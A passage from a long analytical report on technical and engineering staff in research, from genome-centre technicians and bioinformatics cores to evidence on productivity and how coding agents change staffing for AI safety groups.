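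Reads of ordinary quality could meet this standard when combined. If two reads each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong at the same position, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong there 1 time in 10,000. The errors are not always independent, because a difficult stretch of DNA can spoil every read of it, and someone then has to try a different reaction. But a manager could check whether a piece of sequence was good enough without knowing any of the biology.

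Sample preparation was harder to measure. Vokoun (2005), in *Operations capability improvement of a molecular biology laboratory*, studied the group that prepared samples at another large genome centre. The group's output varied greatly in amount and quality, and nobody measured or understood its processes well, although they strongly affected the later steps. Before managers could run the group like a production line, Vokoun had to trace the sources of the quality problems and then introduce production forecasts and "lean" methods, which car makers had developed to cut waste and make output more predictable.

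### How automation changed the jobs

In 1998 the Sanger Centre produced 250,000 reads a month, and its technicians had to pour and load more than 300 gels a day. Julia, one of those technicians, remembered about 20 people making gels in shifts, day and night, to keep the machines running. New machines then replaced the gel slabs with fine tubes called capillaries and loaded their own samples. These machines and pipetting robots helped raise output to a million reads a month by 2000. In 2006 it took only 50 people to produce that many, in half the space.

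Bartlett reports that the whole sequencing workforce numbered more than 300 people in 1999 and about 130 in 2006, and that it produced 25 to 30 million bases a day in both years. The average per person therefore rose from roughly 90,000 bases a day to 210,000. The exact gain is uncertain, because he also reports that output rose about sixfold between 1999 and 2001, which is hard to reconcile with equal totals in 1999 and 2006.

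The remaining production jobs needed less skill. Megan, a production manager, said that the centre was unlikely to hire graduates for them because robots now did much of what she had once done by hand. The finishing teams, however, recruited almost nobody without a degree. A production technician who joined in 2006 therefore had less chance of building a career there by moving into finishing or management than one who had joined ten years earlier. One article that Bartlett cites claimed that a program called Autofinish could take over 85% of a finisher's decisions. Helen, a finisher, felt that she got more done with the new tools but that her work had become more like a factory job.

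Bartlett mostly found people committed to this kind of work, despite having expected them to be alienated by it. Many saw the project as a contest with Celera Genomics, a company trying to sequence the genome first. Their view of the workplace depended on what they had done before. Claudia, who used to work in manufacturing, called it "a glorified factory", but cleaner and with more perks. Abi, who had also worked in a factory, thought the centre was more like a university, because people wandered in and had coffee before they did anything. Those with a scientific background were more likely to regret the loss of variety.

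These interviews probably make the work look better than it was. Managers introduced Bartlett to members of their own teams, and he had no good way of reaching people who had left. People who hated pouring gels in 1998 had probably left by the time of the interviews eight years later.

### Keeping technicians versatile

The Broad Institute grew out of the genome centre at the Whitehead Institute, another of the G5. In Bio-IT World's *The Broad’s Approach to Genome Sequencing (part I)* (2010), Chad Nusbaum, one of the Broad's managers, says that the people who did the production work also did all the technology development. They worked on the line for a period, then had a short "sabbatical" to improve their own job or another part of the process.

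Robert Nicol, who ran production, had previously built refineries and power plants. In his slides, he contrasts an oil platform, which engineers design once using well-understood technology, with a genome centre, where the technology changes quickly and the process never stops changing. A protocol at the Broad might therefore be stable long enough to train people in it, but not long enough for them to build a career on it. Technicians who ran a step every day were well placed to see what was wrong with it, and the sabbaticals gave them time to fix it. In the Broad Institute's *Broad Technology Labs*, Nusbaum credits the Whitehead centre's growth to its commitment to technology development, automation and process improvement. He was describing his own organisation both times, and neither interview includes a technician's view of the system.

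The Joint Genome Institute in California used to have separate technicians for each of its three sequencing platforms, according to a poster by Harmon-Smith (2010). It then combined them into a group of 20, with ten on each shift, and trained many of them on more than one platform. Two of the platforms needed only four technicians a day each, so a single absence would have left either platform without a quarter of its staff that day.

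Versatile technicians could still lose their jobs. The Broad cut 24 posts during the financial crisis of 2008–09, but attributed the cuts to new sequencing technology, not the economy (The Scientist, *Broad cuts 24 genomics staff*). The J. Craig Venter Institute had just cut 29 sequencing jobs after merging its sequencing centres. John Burton, who had managed one of the Sanger Centre's production teams, was teaching science in a school by the time The Scientist published *Life After Sequencing*.

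### Are bioinformaticians scientists or a service?

Cheaper sequencing gave biologists more data than most of them knew how to analyse. Lewis and Bartlett argue in *Inscribing a Discipline* that biology depended on the bioinformaticians who could analyse the data, but biologists controlled much of the funding and the senior posts. They drew on two sets of interviews from between 2004 and 2008, ten at one British university and 31 across five.

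A bioinformatician identified as Dr Kennedy estimated that 90% of the biologists he had dealt with saw his field as a service, whether they knew it or not. He used "bioinformaticist" for people like himself, who did their own research, and "bioinformatician" for those who analysed other people's data. Some of his colleagues had adopted the distinction. Jenkins, a doctoral student, said biologists used to ask him to find a gene for them. He wanted to write programs they could run themselves.

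Lewis and Bartlett compare bioinformaticians to technicians, since both do essential work in the background while a more powerful profession decides what their job is. The comparison is limited because the Sanger Centre's production staff had mostly not come there to be scientists, whereas many bioinformaticians had trained for research and expected to choose their own problems. Being treated as a service therefore disappointed the bioinformaticians more.

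Lewis and Bartlett don't assume that this is bad for science. A biologist who hands over the analysis has more time for biology, and nobody can master everything. But a biologist who doesn't understand the statistics may not notice when a program's assumptions don't suit the data. One molecular biologist told them that he used bioinformatics programs without knowing what the algorithms were. He could have asked a bioinformatician if his university employed one with time to help.

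*Hidden in the Middle* (Lewis, Bartlett and Atkinson, 2016) added a survey sent in 2010–11 to about 1,000 British academics in and around bioinformatics, of whom 326 replied. Much of what it reports concerns differences in what each discipline rewards. Biologists get credit for journal papers and computer scientists for conference talks, while bioinformaticians often judge one another by the software they release for free. A manager at a research funder pointed out that a biology department head could build a mixed team and find that other biologists considered half of its output worthless.

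The complaints are similar to those of research software engineers. One respondent had contributed to several papers in Nature and Science through bioinformatics, but was still told to do "real experiments" to be successful. A professor complained that many administrators couldn't tell bioinformaticians from technicians. Another respondent found it hard to become first author on a paper written with an experimentalist. Lewis and colleagues found that bioinformaticians often ended up in the middle of the author list or were left off it.

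Several of the quoted answers were about the biggest challenge in the field, so complaints are to be expected. Two-thirds of the people who received the survey didn't reply, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to. On the other hand, nearly half of the respondents were lecturers, readers or professors. Bioinformaticians whose whole job was to provide a service probably had less security and less say over their work, and fewer of them replied.

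### When most requests are unusual

Many of those service jobs are in core facilities, central services that run costly laboratory equipment or analysis for many research groups. Jeffrey Chang, who worked in a bioinformatics core, argued in the Nature article *Core Services* (Chang, 2015) that biological data would pile up unless the people who analysed it had proper careers and recognition as creative collaborators. He described the work as "routinely unique". Requests arrived all the time, but they kept differing from one another.

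Others in the field recognised the description. In a Biostars forum discussion under the post *Nature Comment* (rtliu, 2015), one bioinformatician explained that a standard analysis of which genes are active in a sample takes perhaps 15 minutes to set up and less than a day to run, but that difficulties arise when a project is even slightly non-standard. *Applied bioinformaticians are a type of Research Software Engineer* (Sufi, 2015) also endorsed Chang's article, and noted that applied bioinformaticians and research software engineers both struggle to get credit and build careers because employers judge them by narrow traditional measures.

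Unusual projects are hard to price as well as hard to do. Suppose a core has two analysts, who can work 400 days a year between them, and takes on 100 projects. Eighty are standard and need one day each, while the other 20 need 15 days each. The total is 380 days, nearly all the analysts' time, and the unusual projects take up 300 of them. If the core charges every project for one day, it recovers the cost of 100 days and has to fund the other 280 from another source.

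The core could charge everyone for the average of 3.8 days. Biologists with standard projects would then pay almost four times what their analysis costs, and many would learn to run it themselves. If they all did, the core would be left with 300 days of difficult work and payment for 76. These numbers are invented, but any core that charges a flat fee for such a mixture of projects has the same problem. Charging by the day, as several university engineering groups do, avoids this, but the core must then estimate how long an analysis will take before anyone has tried it. If the estimate is too low, a biologist with a fixed grant may not be able to pay.

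A sequencing line had much less of this trouble. Some DNA was harder to sequence, but technicians could put most samples through the same steps and pass the exceptions to finishers. In a bioinformatics core, exceptions can take up most of the staff's time, and there may be nobody to pass them to.

Chang's proposals were mainly about recognition. Researchers who apply for a grant to pay for a core's help like to name staff who have published in the same area, which is difficult for staff who work on a different subject every month. Chang wanted reviewers to look instead at how well the person had worked with biologists before. He thought that being named on the application would also give staff more reason to care about the project. He also proposed giving biologists more chances to learn bioinformatics, so that they could handle some of the simpler requests themselves.

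Cores have also begun to share the routine part of the work. Technology Networks' *The Glue of Genomics* describes a British core team that belongs to nf-core, a community that maintains common standards for analysis pipelines (programs that run a fixed series of steps). nf-core started at Sweden's national genomics facility in Stockholm and now includes people from many countries. A core that uses a shared pipeline doesn't have to write and maintain its own, so its staff have more time for unusual requests. The philanthropic Chan Zuckerberg Initiative sponsors nf-core, and Amazon and Microsoft provide computing credits, but the nf-core team consists largely of volunteers. Some of their time presumably comes out of the work they would otherwise do for their employers' own users.

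## Does dedicated technical staff improve research?

Technical staff could be a poor use of money even though researchers at many universities ask for more engineering time than they can get. Staff might improve research in at least four ways, by helping a group produce more results, making the results better, keeping the group's tools working for longer, or leaving researchers more time for research. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an engineer who spends a year making a program easy to install could add ten years to its life without adding a single paper.

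| Claim | What would support it | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| More results | Groups complete more studies after gaining staff than similar groups do without them | Papers differ in size, and a dataset may count for nothing |
| Better results | Outsiders find fewer errors and can reproduce more of the findings | Famous journals choose papers for novelty as well as soundness |
| Longer-lived tools | More programs still run, and still have users, five years later | A useful program may attract volunteers whoever wrote it |
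| More time for research | Diaries show researchers spending fewer hours on repairs and support | The hours saved may go into meetings |

Most of the quantitative research counts papers, so it mainly tests the claim about the number of results.

### Laboratories at MIT, Strasbourg and Siena

*Bringing the lab back in* (Conti and Liu, 2015) makes the most direct comparison of technicians with other staff. It uses complete staff lists from MIT's biology department for 1966 to 2000, covering 119 PIs and 5,694 laboratory members, to estimate how a laboratory's yearly output varied with the number of people of each type.

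*Who to Hire?*, Howie's article for a laboratory supplier, gives the sizes of the effects. The average laboratory had about five postdocs, three graduate students and two technicians. The laboratories published 7,844 papers over 1,482 laboratory-years, or about 5.3 a year each. An extra postdoc was associated with 0.31 more papers a year, an increase of roughly 6%, and an extra graduate student with 0.14 more. An extra technician made no apparent difference.

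The results differed for papers in Science, Nature or Cell, which made up about 15% of the total. Technicians increased the chance of publishing in these journals about as much as graduate students did, and as much as postdocs who had won their own fellowships. Postdocs without fellowships made no detectable difference.

Perhaps technicians make difficult experiments possible, and those lead to a few important papers instead of many small ones. Liu similarly guessed that graduate students may be better placed to work on long, risky projects. But the result for postdocs suggests another explanation. Fellowships probably go to people who were already promising and could choose to join the best laboratories, and holding one doesn't make anyone better at experiments. Likewise, technicians may have been more common in laboratories that would have published in Nature anyway.

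The finding that technicians added nothing to total output is uncertain too. Their numbers stayed roughly constant over the period while the number of postdocs grew, so there may have been less variation from which to estimate the technicians' effect.

In *Does research organization influence academic production?*, Carayol and Matt studied more than 80 laboratories at Louis Pasteur University in Strasbourg between 1993 and 2000. They sorted the laboratories into five types by staff and by output of papers and patents. Some combinations of staff, notably full-time researchers working alongside university professors, were associated with high publication. Carayol and Matt also highlighted the role of non-researchers, but a typology like this can't show what would happen if a particular laboratory hired a technician.

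A second Strasbourg study, *Individual and Collective Determinants of Academic Scientists' Productivity*, covered more than a thousand academics. They published less in larger laboratories, and more where their colleagues were productive or the laboratory had foreign postdocs. The makeup of a laboratory therefore seems to matter more than its size.

The Italian evidence looks more favourable to technical staff. *Crossing the hurdle* (Baccini, Barabesi and colleagues, 2013) studied 942 permanent researchers at the University of Siena from 2008 to 2010. It estimated separately whether researchers published anything and how much the active ones published. Researchers did better in departments with more technical and administrative staff per researcher. Their odds of having nothing in the university's publication repository were 74% lower, apparently for each additional staff member per researcher.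 If a fifth of a department's researchers had nothing in the repository, that reduction in the odds would lower the share to about 6%.

However, a department of 30 researchers would have to hire 30 people to reach that level. The measure also counts technicians and secretaries together, so secretaries might be responsible for most of the effect. Baccini and colleagues point out that the departments with the most support staff were in the experimental sciences, where staff work in the laboratories and help manage well-funded projects.

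In the Siena data, researchers who went to more faculty meetings tended to publish less, but a heavier teaching load didn't significantly reduce publication. If extra teaching hours barely reduce publication, a technician who saves a researcher the same number of hours may not increase it much either.

### Successful laboratories can afford more staff

All these studies compare groups that chose and paid for their own staff, which can be misleading. Suppose 50 rich laboratories publish six papers a year each and 50 poor ones publish three. Forty of the rich laboratories have a technician, but only ten of the poor ones do. Even if technicians had no effect on output, the laboratories with a technician would average 5.4 papers a year and those without would average 3.6.

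Suppose rich laboratories publish more and are more likely to have technicians, so that the 50 laboratories with technicians publish an average of 5.4 papers a year and the 50 without publish 3.6. Someone who compared only the averages would wrongly credit each technician with 1.8 papers a year. A researcher who knew which laboratories were rich could remove this error by comparing them only with each other. Nobody can adjust in the same way when a funder pays for a technician because of a promising idea that hasn't yet produced a paper.

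Following the same laboratory over time controls for fixed differences between laboratories, such as having a famous PI. It doesn't control for good results bringing in money that pays for staff, which can make staff look more useful than they are. The bias can also go the other way. A PI may hire a technician because the equipment keeps breaking, and the laboratory would then look unproductive just when the technician was most useful.

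Universities with more technicians also tend to have other advantages. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (2022) combines data on 78,802 academics at 262 American universities. It attributes the effect of prestigious universities on output to their greater supply of funded graduate students and postdocs. A study that compared technicians across universities without counting students could easily credit the technicians with the students' work.

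### What papers leave out

Paper counts can also miss technical work. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) matched each paper's authors to the people who had contributed to the associated code on GitHub, a website for sharing software. In 28.6% of 19,900 papers, at least one code contributor didn't match any author.

That figure overstates the number of people left off papers. When Brown and colleagues checked 200 of the unmatched contributors, 39% were probably not authors, 30.5% were authors whom the matching program had missed, and the rest were unclear. Still, many of the non-authors had changed the code, not just its documentation, and the top quarter of them had made about a tenth or more of all recorded changes.

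Brown and colleagues also found that each additional author who contributed code was associated with 4.2% more citations, but the association was no longer significant after they adjusted for field, article type and open access. Citations are a poor measure of whether code is correct, so this result is weak evidence about quality. The analysis also left out projects whose code was still changing more than 90 days after publication, so it provides no evidence about how long tools last.

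Authors who always contributed code had an h-index about 62% lower than authors who never did. A person's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. Much of the gap probably reflects age, since last authors are usually senior and only 8% of them wrote code, compared with 70% of first authors. But a gap remained within each group, at 22% among people who were mostly first authors and 46% among those who were mostly last authors, so age may not explain all of it.

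Conti and Liu avoided part of this problem by using staff lists and counting all of a laboratory's papers, so they could detect an effect of technicians who weren't authors. They warn that estimating a laboratory's size from author lists may cause severe bias. Their method still does not count papers that a laboratory's tools lead to in other laboratories.

In *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (2018), Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh followed 71,164 named authors in astronomy, 20,704 in ecology and 17,646 in robotics. The share who spent their whole career as supporting authors, without leading a paper, rose from 25% in the 1960s to 60%. Over roughly the same period, the time it took for half of a cohort to stop publishing fell from 35 years to five.

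John Walsh, one of the study's three researchers, thinks universities lack a career system that recognises supporting scientists, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams*. The category includes technicians and staff scientists, but also postdocs who left before leading a paper, so shorter careers alone would raise the share of people who never lead one. A technician who still works but is no longer named on papers would also count as having left. Science evidently depends on more people in supporting roles than it used to, but this doesn't show whether a laboratory does better work when it employs them permanently.

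### The 2014 software survey

Campaigners for research software engineers often cite the Software Sustainability Institute's survey of British researchers, in which 92% said they used research software. The institute ran it in 2014, inviting 1,000 randomly chosen researchers at each of 15 universities, and 417 replied. *It's impossible to conduct research without software* (Hettrick, 2014) reports that about 70% said their work would not be practical without software.

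With 417 replies, the margin of error on the 70% is about four percentage points. The 97% who didn't reply are a bigger concern, because people who care about software are more likely to answer questions about it. But both survey results are so high that the general conclusion is probably safe. In *Research software at the University of Southampton*, Hettrick, Brown and Crouch also found near-universal software use in all but one faculty in 2019.

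A Software Sustainability Institute article on researchers' reliance on software draws on a survey that asked what would happen if all the software disappeared. The survey didn't measure what one more engineer would add, which is what a PI needs to know. A group that can't work without software may still gain nothing from another engineer if its software already works reliably. The article calls hiring people with the necessary skills "the obvious solution", but that doesn't follow from the survey.

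The most popular packages were Matlab, R, SPSS and Excel. Others already maintain these, so a researcher who can't work without Excel may still not need an engineer. The need also varies widely by field. Among researchers funded mainly by the research council for particle physics and astronomy, 93% wrote their own software, compared with 10% of those funded by the arts and humanities council.

In the survey, 21% of the researchers who wrote software had no training in how to do it, which is better evidence of a problem than the survey's more famous figures. In the Southampton survey, about two-thirds of the staff who wrote software thought they had too little training to make it reliable. Hettrick and his Southampton colleagues argue that researchers waste effort rebuilding software they can't trust. An engineer might prevent that, but so might a training course, which would cost much less.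 Neither survey compared hiring engineers with training researchers.

### Would students or postdocs be a better use of the money?

A PI who can afford one more person has a good case for choosing a postdoc. In the MIT data, having a postdoc was associated with more papers, but having a technician was not. The Scientist described a study of about 400 British laboratories in which postdocs were three times as productive as doctoral students, measured by authorship. The study of American universities also supports choosing a postdoc, as it found that funded students and postdocs accounted for the advantage of prestigious universities.

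Students and postdocs also learn to do research while they work, and some go on to lead their own groups, so a lab that hires an engineer instead trains fewer future scientists. A student who writes her own analysis also knows its assumptions, while a scientist who receives a finished chart may not know which data points to distrust.

Conti and Liu counted all of a laboratory's papers, including any that a technician had made possible for somebody else, so the measure isn't unfair just because technicians don't write papers. A stronger objection is that a few years of one laboratory's papers don't measure what the laboratory loses when people who know how its tools work leave. The MIT staff lists cover 5,694 people and 20,324 member-years, an average stay of about three and a half years.

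How much work a group loses to this turnover depends on the handover. Suppose three students look after a program in turn for three years each, with two handovers. If the code is well documented, each new student might need six months to learn it, and the group loses one year of work out of nine. If each new student has to rewrite the program instead, which takes 18 months, the group loses three years.

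An engineer who stayed for all nine years would avoid those losses. If she otherwise worked at the same speed, she would be worth up to 12.5% more per year than the students in the first case (9/8 = 1.125) and 50% more in the second (9/6 = 1.5). The numbers are invented, but they suggest that turnover alone rarely justifies a much higher salary when the group documents its code. The comparison also depends on the engineer staying, which she may not do on a two-year contract.

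Postdocs don't always leave quickly either. *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts* (Menard and Shinton, 2022) reports that about a third of researchers in British universities have spent more than ten years on temporary contracts. Some of them are probably doing an engineer's job under another title, and their groups keep the knowledge for as long as the grants continue. *There are alternatives* models typical German university institutes in which 72% to 82% of employees have fixed-term contracts. It assumes that a contract lasts 20 months on average, so somebody employed for six years would have had about four contracts.

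In a second paper on MIT's biology department, *The (Changing) Knowledge Production Function*, Conti and Liu found that later cohorts of trainees took longer to publish their first paper as lead author and led fewer papers overall. One of their explanations is that trainees now have more to learn. If so, students who also maintain their group's software give up more than they used to.

A postdoc therefore looks like the better choice for one well-defined study whose code can be thrown away afterwards, and an engineer for a tool that several people will depend on for longer than any of them will stay. This is an inference from how long people stay, since none of these studies measured how long the tools lasted.

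### Allotting engineers by lottery

A university with more requests for engineers than it can meet could learn more about whether they improve research by assigning them by lottery. It would first reject projects that its engineers couldn't do or that made no scientific sense, then choose at random among the rest, perhaps with a separate draw for each field so that one field didn't win every place by chance. Because chance would decide who got an engineer, the groups with and without one should be alike on average in money, talent and everything else.

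Suppose each winner gets an engineer half time for six months, like the biologist with the cell-tracking program. A second group of applicants, also chosen by lot, gets the equivalent in money to spend on a student or postdoc. The rest wait for a year or more and serve as the comparison. The university would have to fund this centrally, because a PI who pays for an engineer from her own grant won't let a draw decide whether she gets one.

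Each of the four claims would need its own measure. The university could count papers, datasets and software releases to measure the number of results. To check quality, it could pay an outsider who doesn't know which groups had an engineer to rerun a published analysis and look for errors. A few years later, somebody could try to install each program on a new computer to see whether it still installs. Researchers could keep a diary for one week every few months to show whether they had gained time.

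The analysis should classify every group by the result of the draw, even if a winner never used her engineer or a loser found money to hire one. Leaving those groups out would bring back selection bias, because determined or well-funded PIs differ from the others.

Some of these questions need far more groups than others. Suppose 40% of programs would still install and run after three years without an engineer, and 60% would with one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of groups needed on each side is about

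(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.

A modest lottery could show whether engineers make tools last longer, but probably not whether they lead to more papers. A team of 14 engineers could do 56 half-time, six-month projects a year if it had no other work, so a few universities together could run enough projects to test how long tools last. If laboratories publish 5.3 papers a year and vary no more than chance would predict, detecting an increase of 0.31 papers over one year would take nearly 900 laboratories in each group. Real laboratories vary more than that, so the number needed would be higher.

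If a university won't draw lots, it could use the scores its selection committee already gives to compare groups just above the cut-off with those just below it. These groups should be much alike, so a large difference between them afterwards would probably come from the engineer. *Stimulating Collaborations* (Carayol, Henry and Lanoë, 2022) used reviewers' grades in a similar way to estimate the effects of a French programme that funded clusters of researchers. But only groups near the cut-off are informative, which leaves a smaller sample than a lottery would.

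Both designs suit short projects better than permanent posts. The engineers who know a group's science best may have been there for years, and no university creates enough permanent posts to run a useful lottery. For these posts, it might be more practical to compare universities that set up engineering teams in different years, and to start tracking their software before the engineers arrive.

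## Where does AI safety research differ from these precedents?

Most of the evidence on technical staff comes from biology departments, physics laboratories and genome centres, and an AI safety group differs from all of them in some ways. Its engineers may be able to earn much more elsewhere, its experiments are shorter, and the most capable models belong to companies. Choosing an experiment is also harder to separate from building it in machine learning. The most important difference is probably coding agents, because they might do the work that the older sciences hired people to do.

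### Pay

AI companies want the same skills that a safety group needs. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer* posting offered $140,000 to $200,000 a year in San Francisco, plus health insurance and pension contributions. Three years' salary at the midpoint is $510,000, which would be hard to fit into an ordinary academic grant. The center wanted people with published research, so someone hired only to maintain software might cost less.

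Even before the AI boom, British universities paid most RSEs far less than industry paid developers, and the companies that build the leading models probably pay well above the industry average. Even current salaries would be hard to compare, because a company may expect its research engineers to do their own research, which a university rarely expects of an RSE.

CERN's low turnover suggests that an employer can keep engineers without matching the best pay. But a secure contract that makes up for a modest pay gap may not make up for a very large one. The precedents are therefore a weaker guide to whether a university could recruit an engineer for safety work. The pay gap also strengthens the case for sharing an engineer, since one day a week from someone paid $170,000 costs $34,000 a year in salary. A nonprofit may also attract people who care about its purpose and will accept lower pay,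 though they may not stay if they keep getting better offers for several years.

### Experiments that last weeks

CERN's engineers maintain accelerators that run for decades, whereas a safety experiment can take only days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article about the company's use of its own models, describes two researchers who spent about a week studying whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

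The tools don't last long either. He, Agarwal and colleagues' *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a software company with records of its developers using Cursor, a coding tool, from February 2025. The developers also had Claude Code by July, and the company dropped Cursor in February 2026. METR replaced its own evaluation platform in about a year.

CERN's example applies less well to AI safety research, because it makes little sense to build a career around one tool that the group may soon abandon. There is still a case for keeping the same engineer across experiments. An engineer who needs two weeks to learn a group's code would lose half of a four-week experiment, but only about 4% of a year spent on a series of them.

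Some parts of AI safety research also have to stay the same for years. To compare how often this year's models and last year's deceive people, a group must be sure that its evaluation tool still counts refusals the same way. Princeton's embedded engineers are a better precedent for this than CERN's magnet specialists, and so are the Broad Institute's technicians, who kept revising the process they ran.

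### Models that belong to companies

A physicist whose university belongs to one of the LHC collaborations can work with data from the world's most powerful accelerator. Safety researchers have no comparable right of access to the most capable AI models, and hiring an engineer won't give them one.

Research groups outside the AI companies can still do a lot with paid access to commercial models and with models whose weights are public. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents $3,000 each to spend on Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's paid service. One agent used the much smaller Qwen and Llama models, whose weights are public, for some of the experiments, and some runs took only about seven hours of GPU time. An engineer should be as useful to a group doing this kind of work as an RSE is to other groups that depend on computing.

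Outside groups have difficulty testing whether a result also holds for the largest models. Anthropic later gave the problem of weak supervision to its own agents, and their solution didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An outside group with excellent engineers could have found the same solution but would have had no way to discover that it didn't transfer cleanly. Anthropic's charts also show internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its later release, so the company's researchers evidently had the model before outsiders did.

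Some safety work can hardly be done outside a company. To put a safety method into a product, engineers must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS Research reports that nobody outside the leading companies can study this.

The difference in ownership therefore weakens the comparison with CERN most, because CERN's engineers keep a machine running for thousands of outside users. It weakens the comparison with university RSEs less, because their groups already choose questions they have the equipment to answer.

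### Can research and engineering be separated?

Genome centres could separate research from production because the method was stable and the product was easy to count. Several AI organisations have instead given scientists and engineers a single job title.

Building a machine-learning experiment involves many research decisions. Whoever writes the code for a lie-detector study has to choose the questions, decide how to score a refusal, and judge whether a surprising number is a discovery or a bug. An engineer must either slow the work by asking the scientist about each decision or make the decisions herself, which means doing research despite her title.

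Anthropic likewise describes day-to-day research as largely a series of decisions about what to do next. It examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. Classifying the crashing run as engineering or as research seems arbitrary.

Kirgis and colleagues partly tested whether the two can be separated. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents had six days to answer each question and write a paper, which one of the original authors then graded.

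The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments, and traced one suspicious result to a statistical error. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them. Most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand by Kirgis et al. had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

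The agents wrote working code but failed at the research, which makes engineering and research look separable. However, the graders mostly criticized how the agents had designed their experiments. The agents had picked examples by hand, run tests too small to detect much, and drawn a general conclusion from a few failures. One of them planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

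Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a second AI system, running GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the papers.

People who favour separate roles can reply that plenty of technical work, such as maintaining backups, managing access rights and keeping a cluster running, involves no research decisions. METR and FAR.AI each give most of their technical staff the same title, yet both have advertised for infrastructure engineers. The shared title may matter more for status than for the division of labour, because it keeps engineers off the lower career ladder that technicians had in older sciences. It also creates a risk that people will leave maintenance to one another if everyone's next job depends on papers.

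The close ties between research and engineering in AI safety make the genome centres' production line a weaker precedent, except for repetitive tasks such as running a standard evaluation on every new model. They make embedded engineers a stronger one, because these engineers know enough of the science to make small research decisions well.

### How much of the coding do agents do?

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic sells Claude and these are its own figures, though it says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that Claude had multiplied their output by about four. Anthropic thinks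 the true figure was somewhat lower.

A study by He and colleagues offers a check from outside the AI laboratories. It followed 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's head of technology asked engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged, and after ten months they had nearly done so. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and then kept rising with use.

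Developers chose when to start using the AI tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company also put no limit on spending for the tools. The gain was about 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Safety groups mostly work with recent code, where the gain was larger.

METR has tried to measure how AI affects developers' speed in trials that randomly assign whether a developer may use it on each task. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. They believed it had made them 20% faster, as Spychala, Sauze and colleagues (2025) note in *Is AI After My Job?*, a discussion of the future of research software engineering.

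METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks AI probably helped more than this. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

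People's own estimates are higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the effort behind contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. From April to June 2026, a quarter of contributors' working days produced at least 12 hours' worth of work, up from 7% in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI says this falls short of causal evidence. Agents very probably speed up coding now, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

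### From code to finished software

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. People who used autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. New apps became more common in online marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps didn't rise.

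Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither is a good substitute for the other.

A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. If the amount of code X and the human effort H count equally, output is

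Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. When X and H are both 1, Y is 1. If agents raise X to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24, and even unlimited code can't take it past 1.26. If people also become 50% more effective at their part, Y reaches 1.80. Without agents, the same improvement in human work would have raised Y only to 1.16.

The equal weights are an assumption, and research differs from releasing apps. But if something similar is true of a safety group, an engineer who makes results quicker to check becomes more valuable once the group adopts agents.

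### Who checks the code?

The company in He and colleagues' study fell behind on checking. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number without human review grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The share on which human reviewers wrote comments fell from 39% to 21%.

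Developers did not undo merged changes more often than before, but this is less reassuring for research than for a company whose customers complain when something breaks. If a change makes an evaluation tool count refusals as honest answers, the tool doesn't crash, and nobody will undo the change until someone notices that the results are wrong.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at this problem in AI research itself, using open-source code from 224 organisations. Human reviewers looked at about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace. The gap disappeared after an adjustment for who had contributed the code, so it may have more to do with a few prolific contributors than with AI. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from "fleet operators",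 presumably people who run many agents at once. These contributors were already atypical before the agents arrived, when humans reviewed only about 50% of their pull requests.

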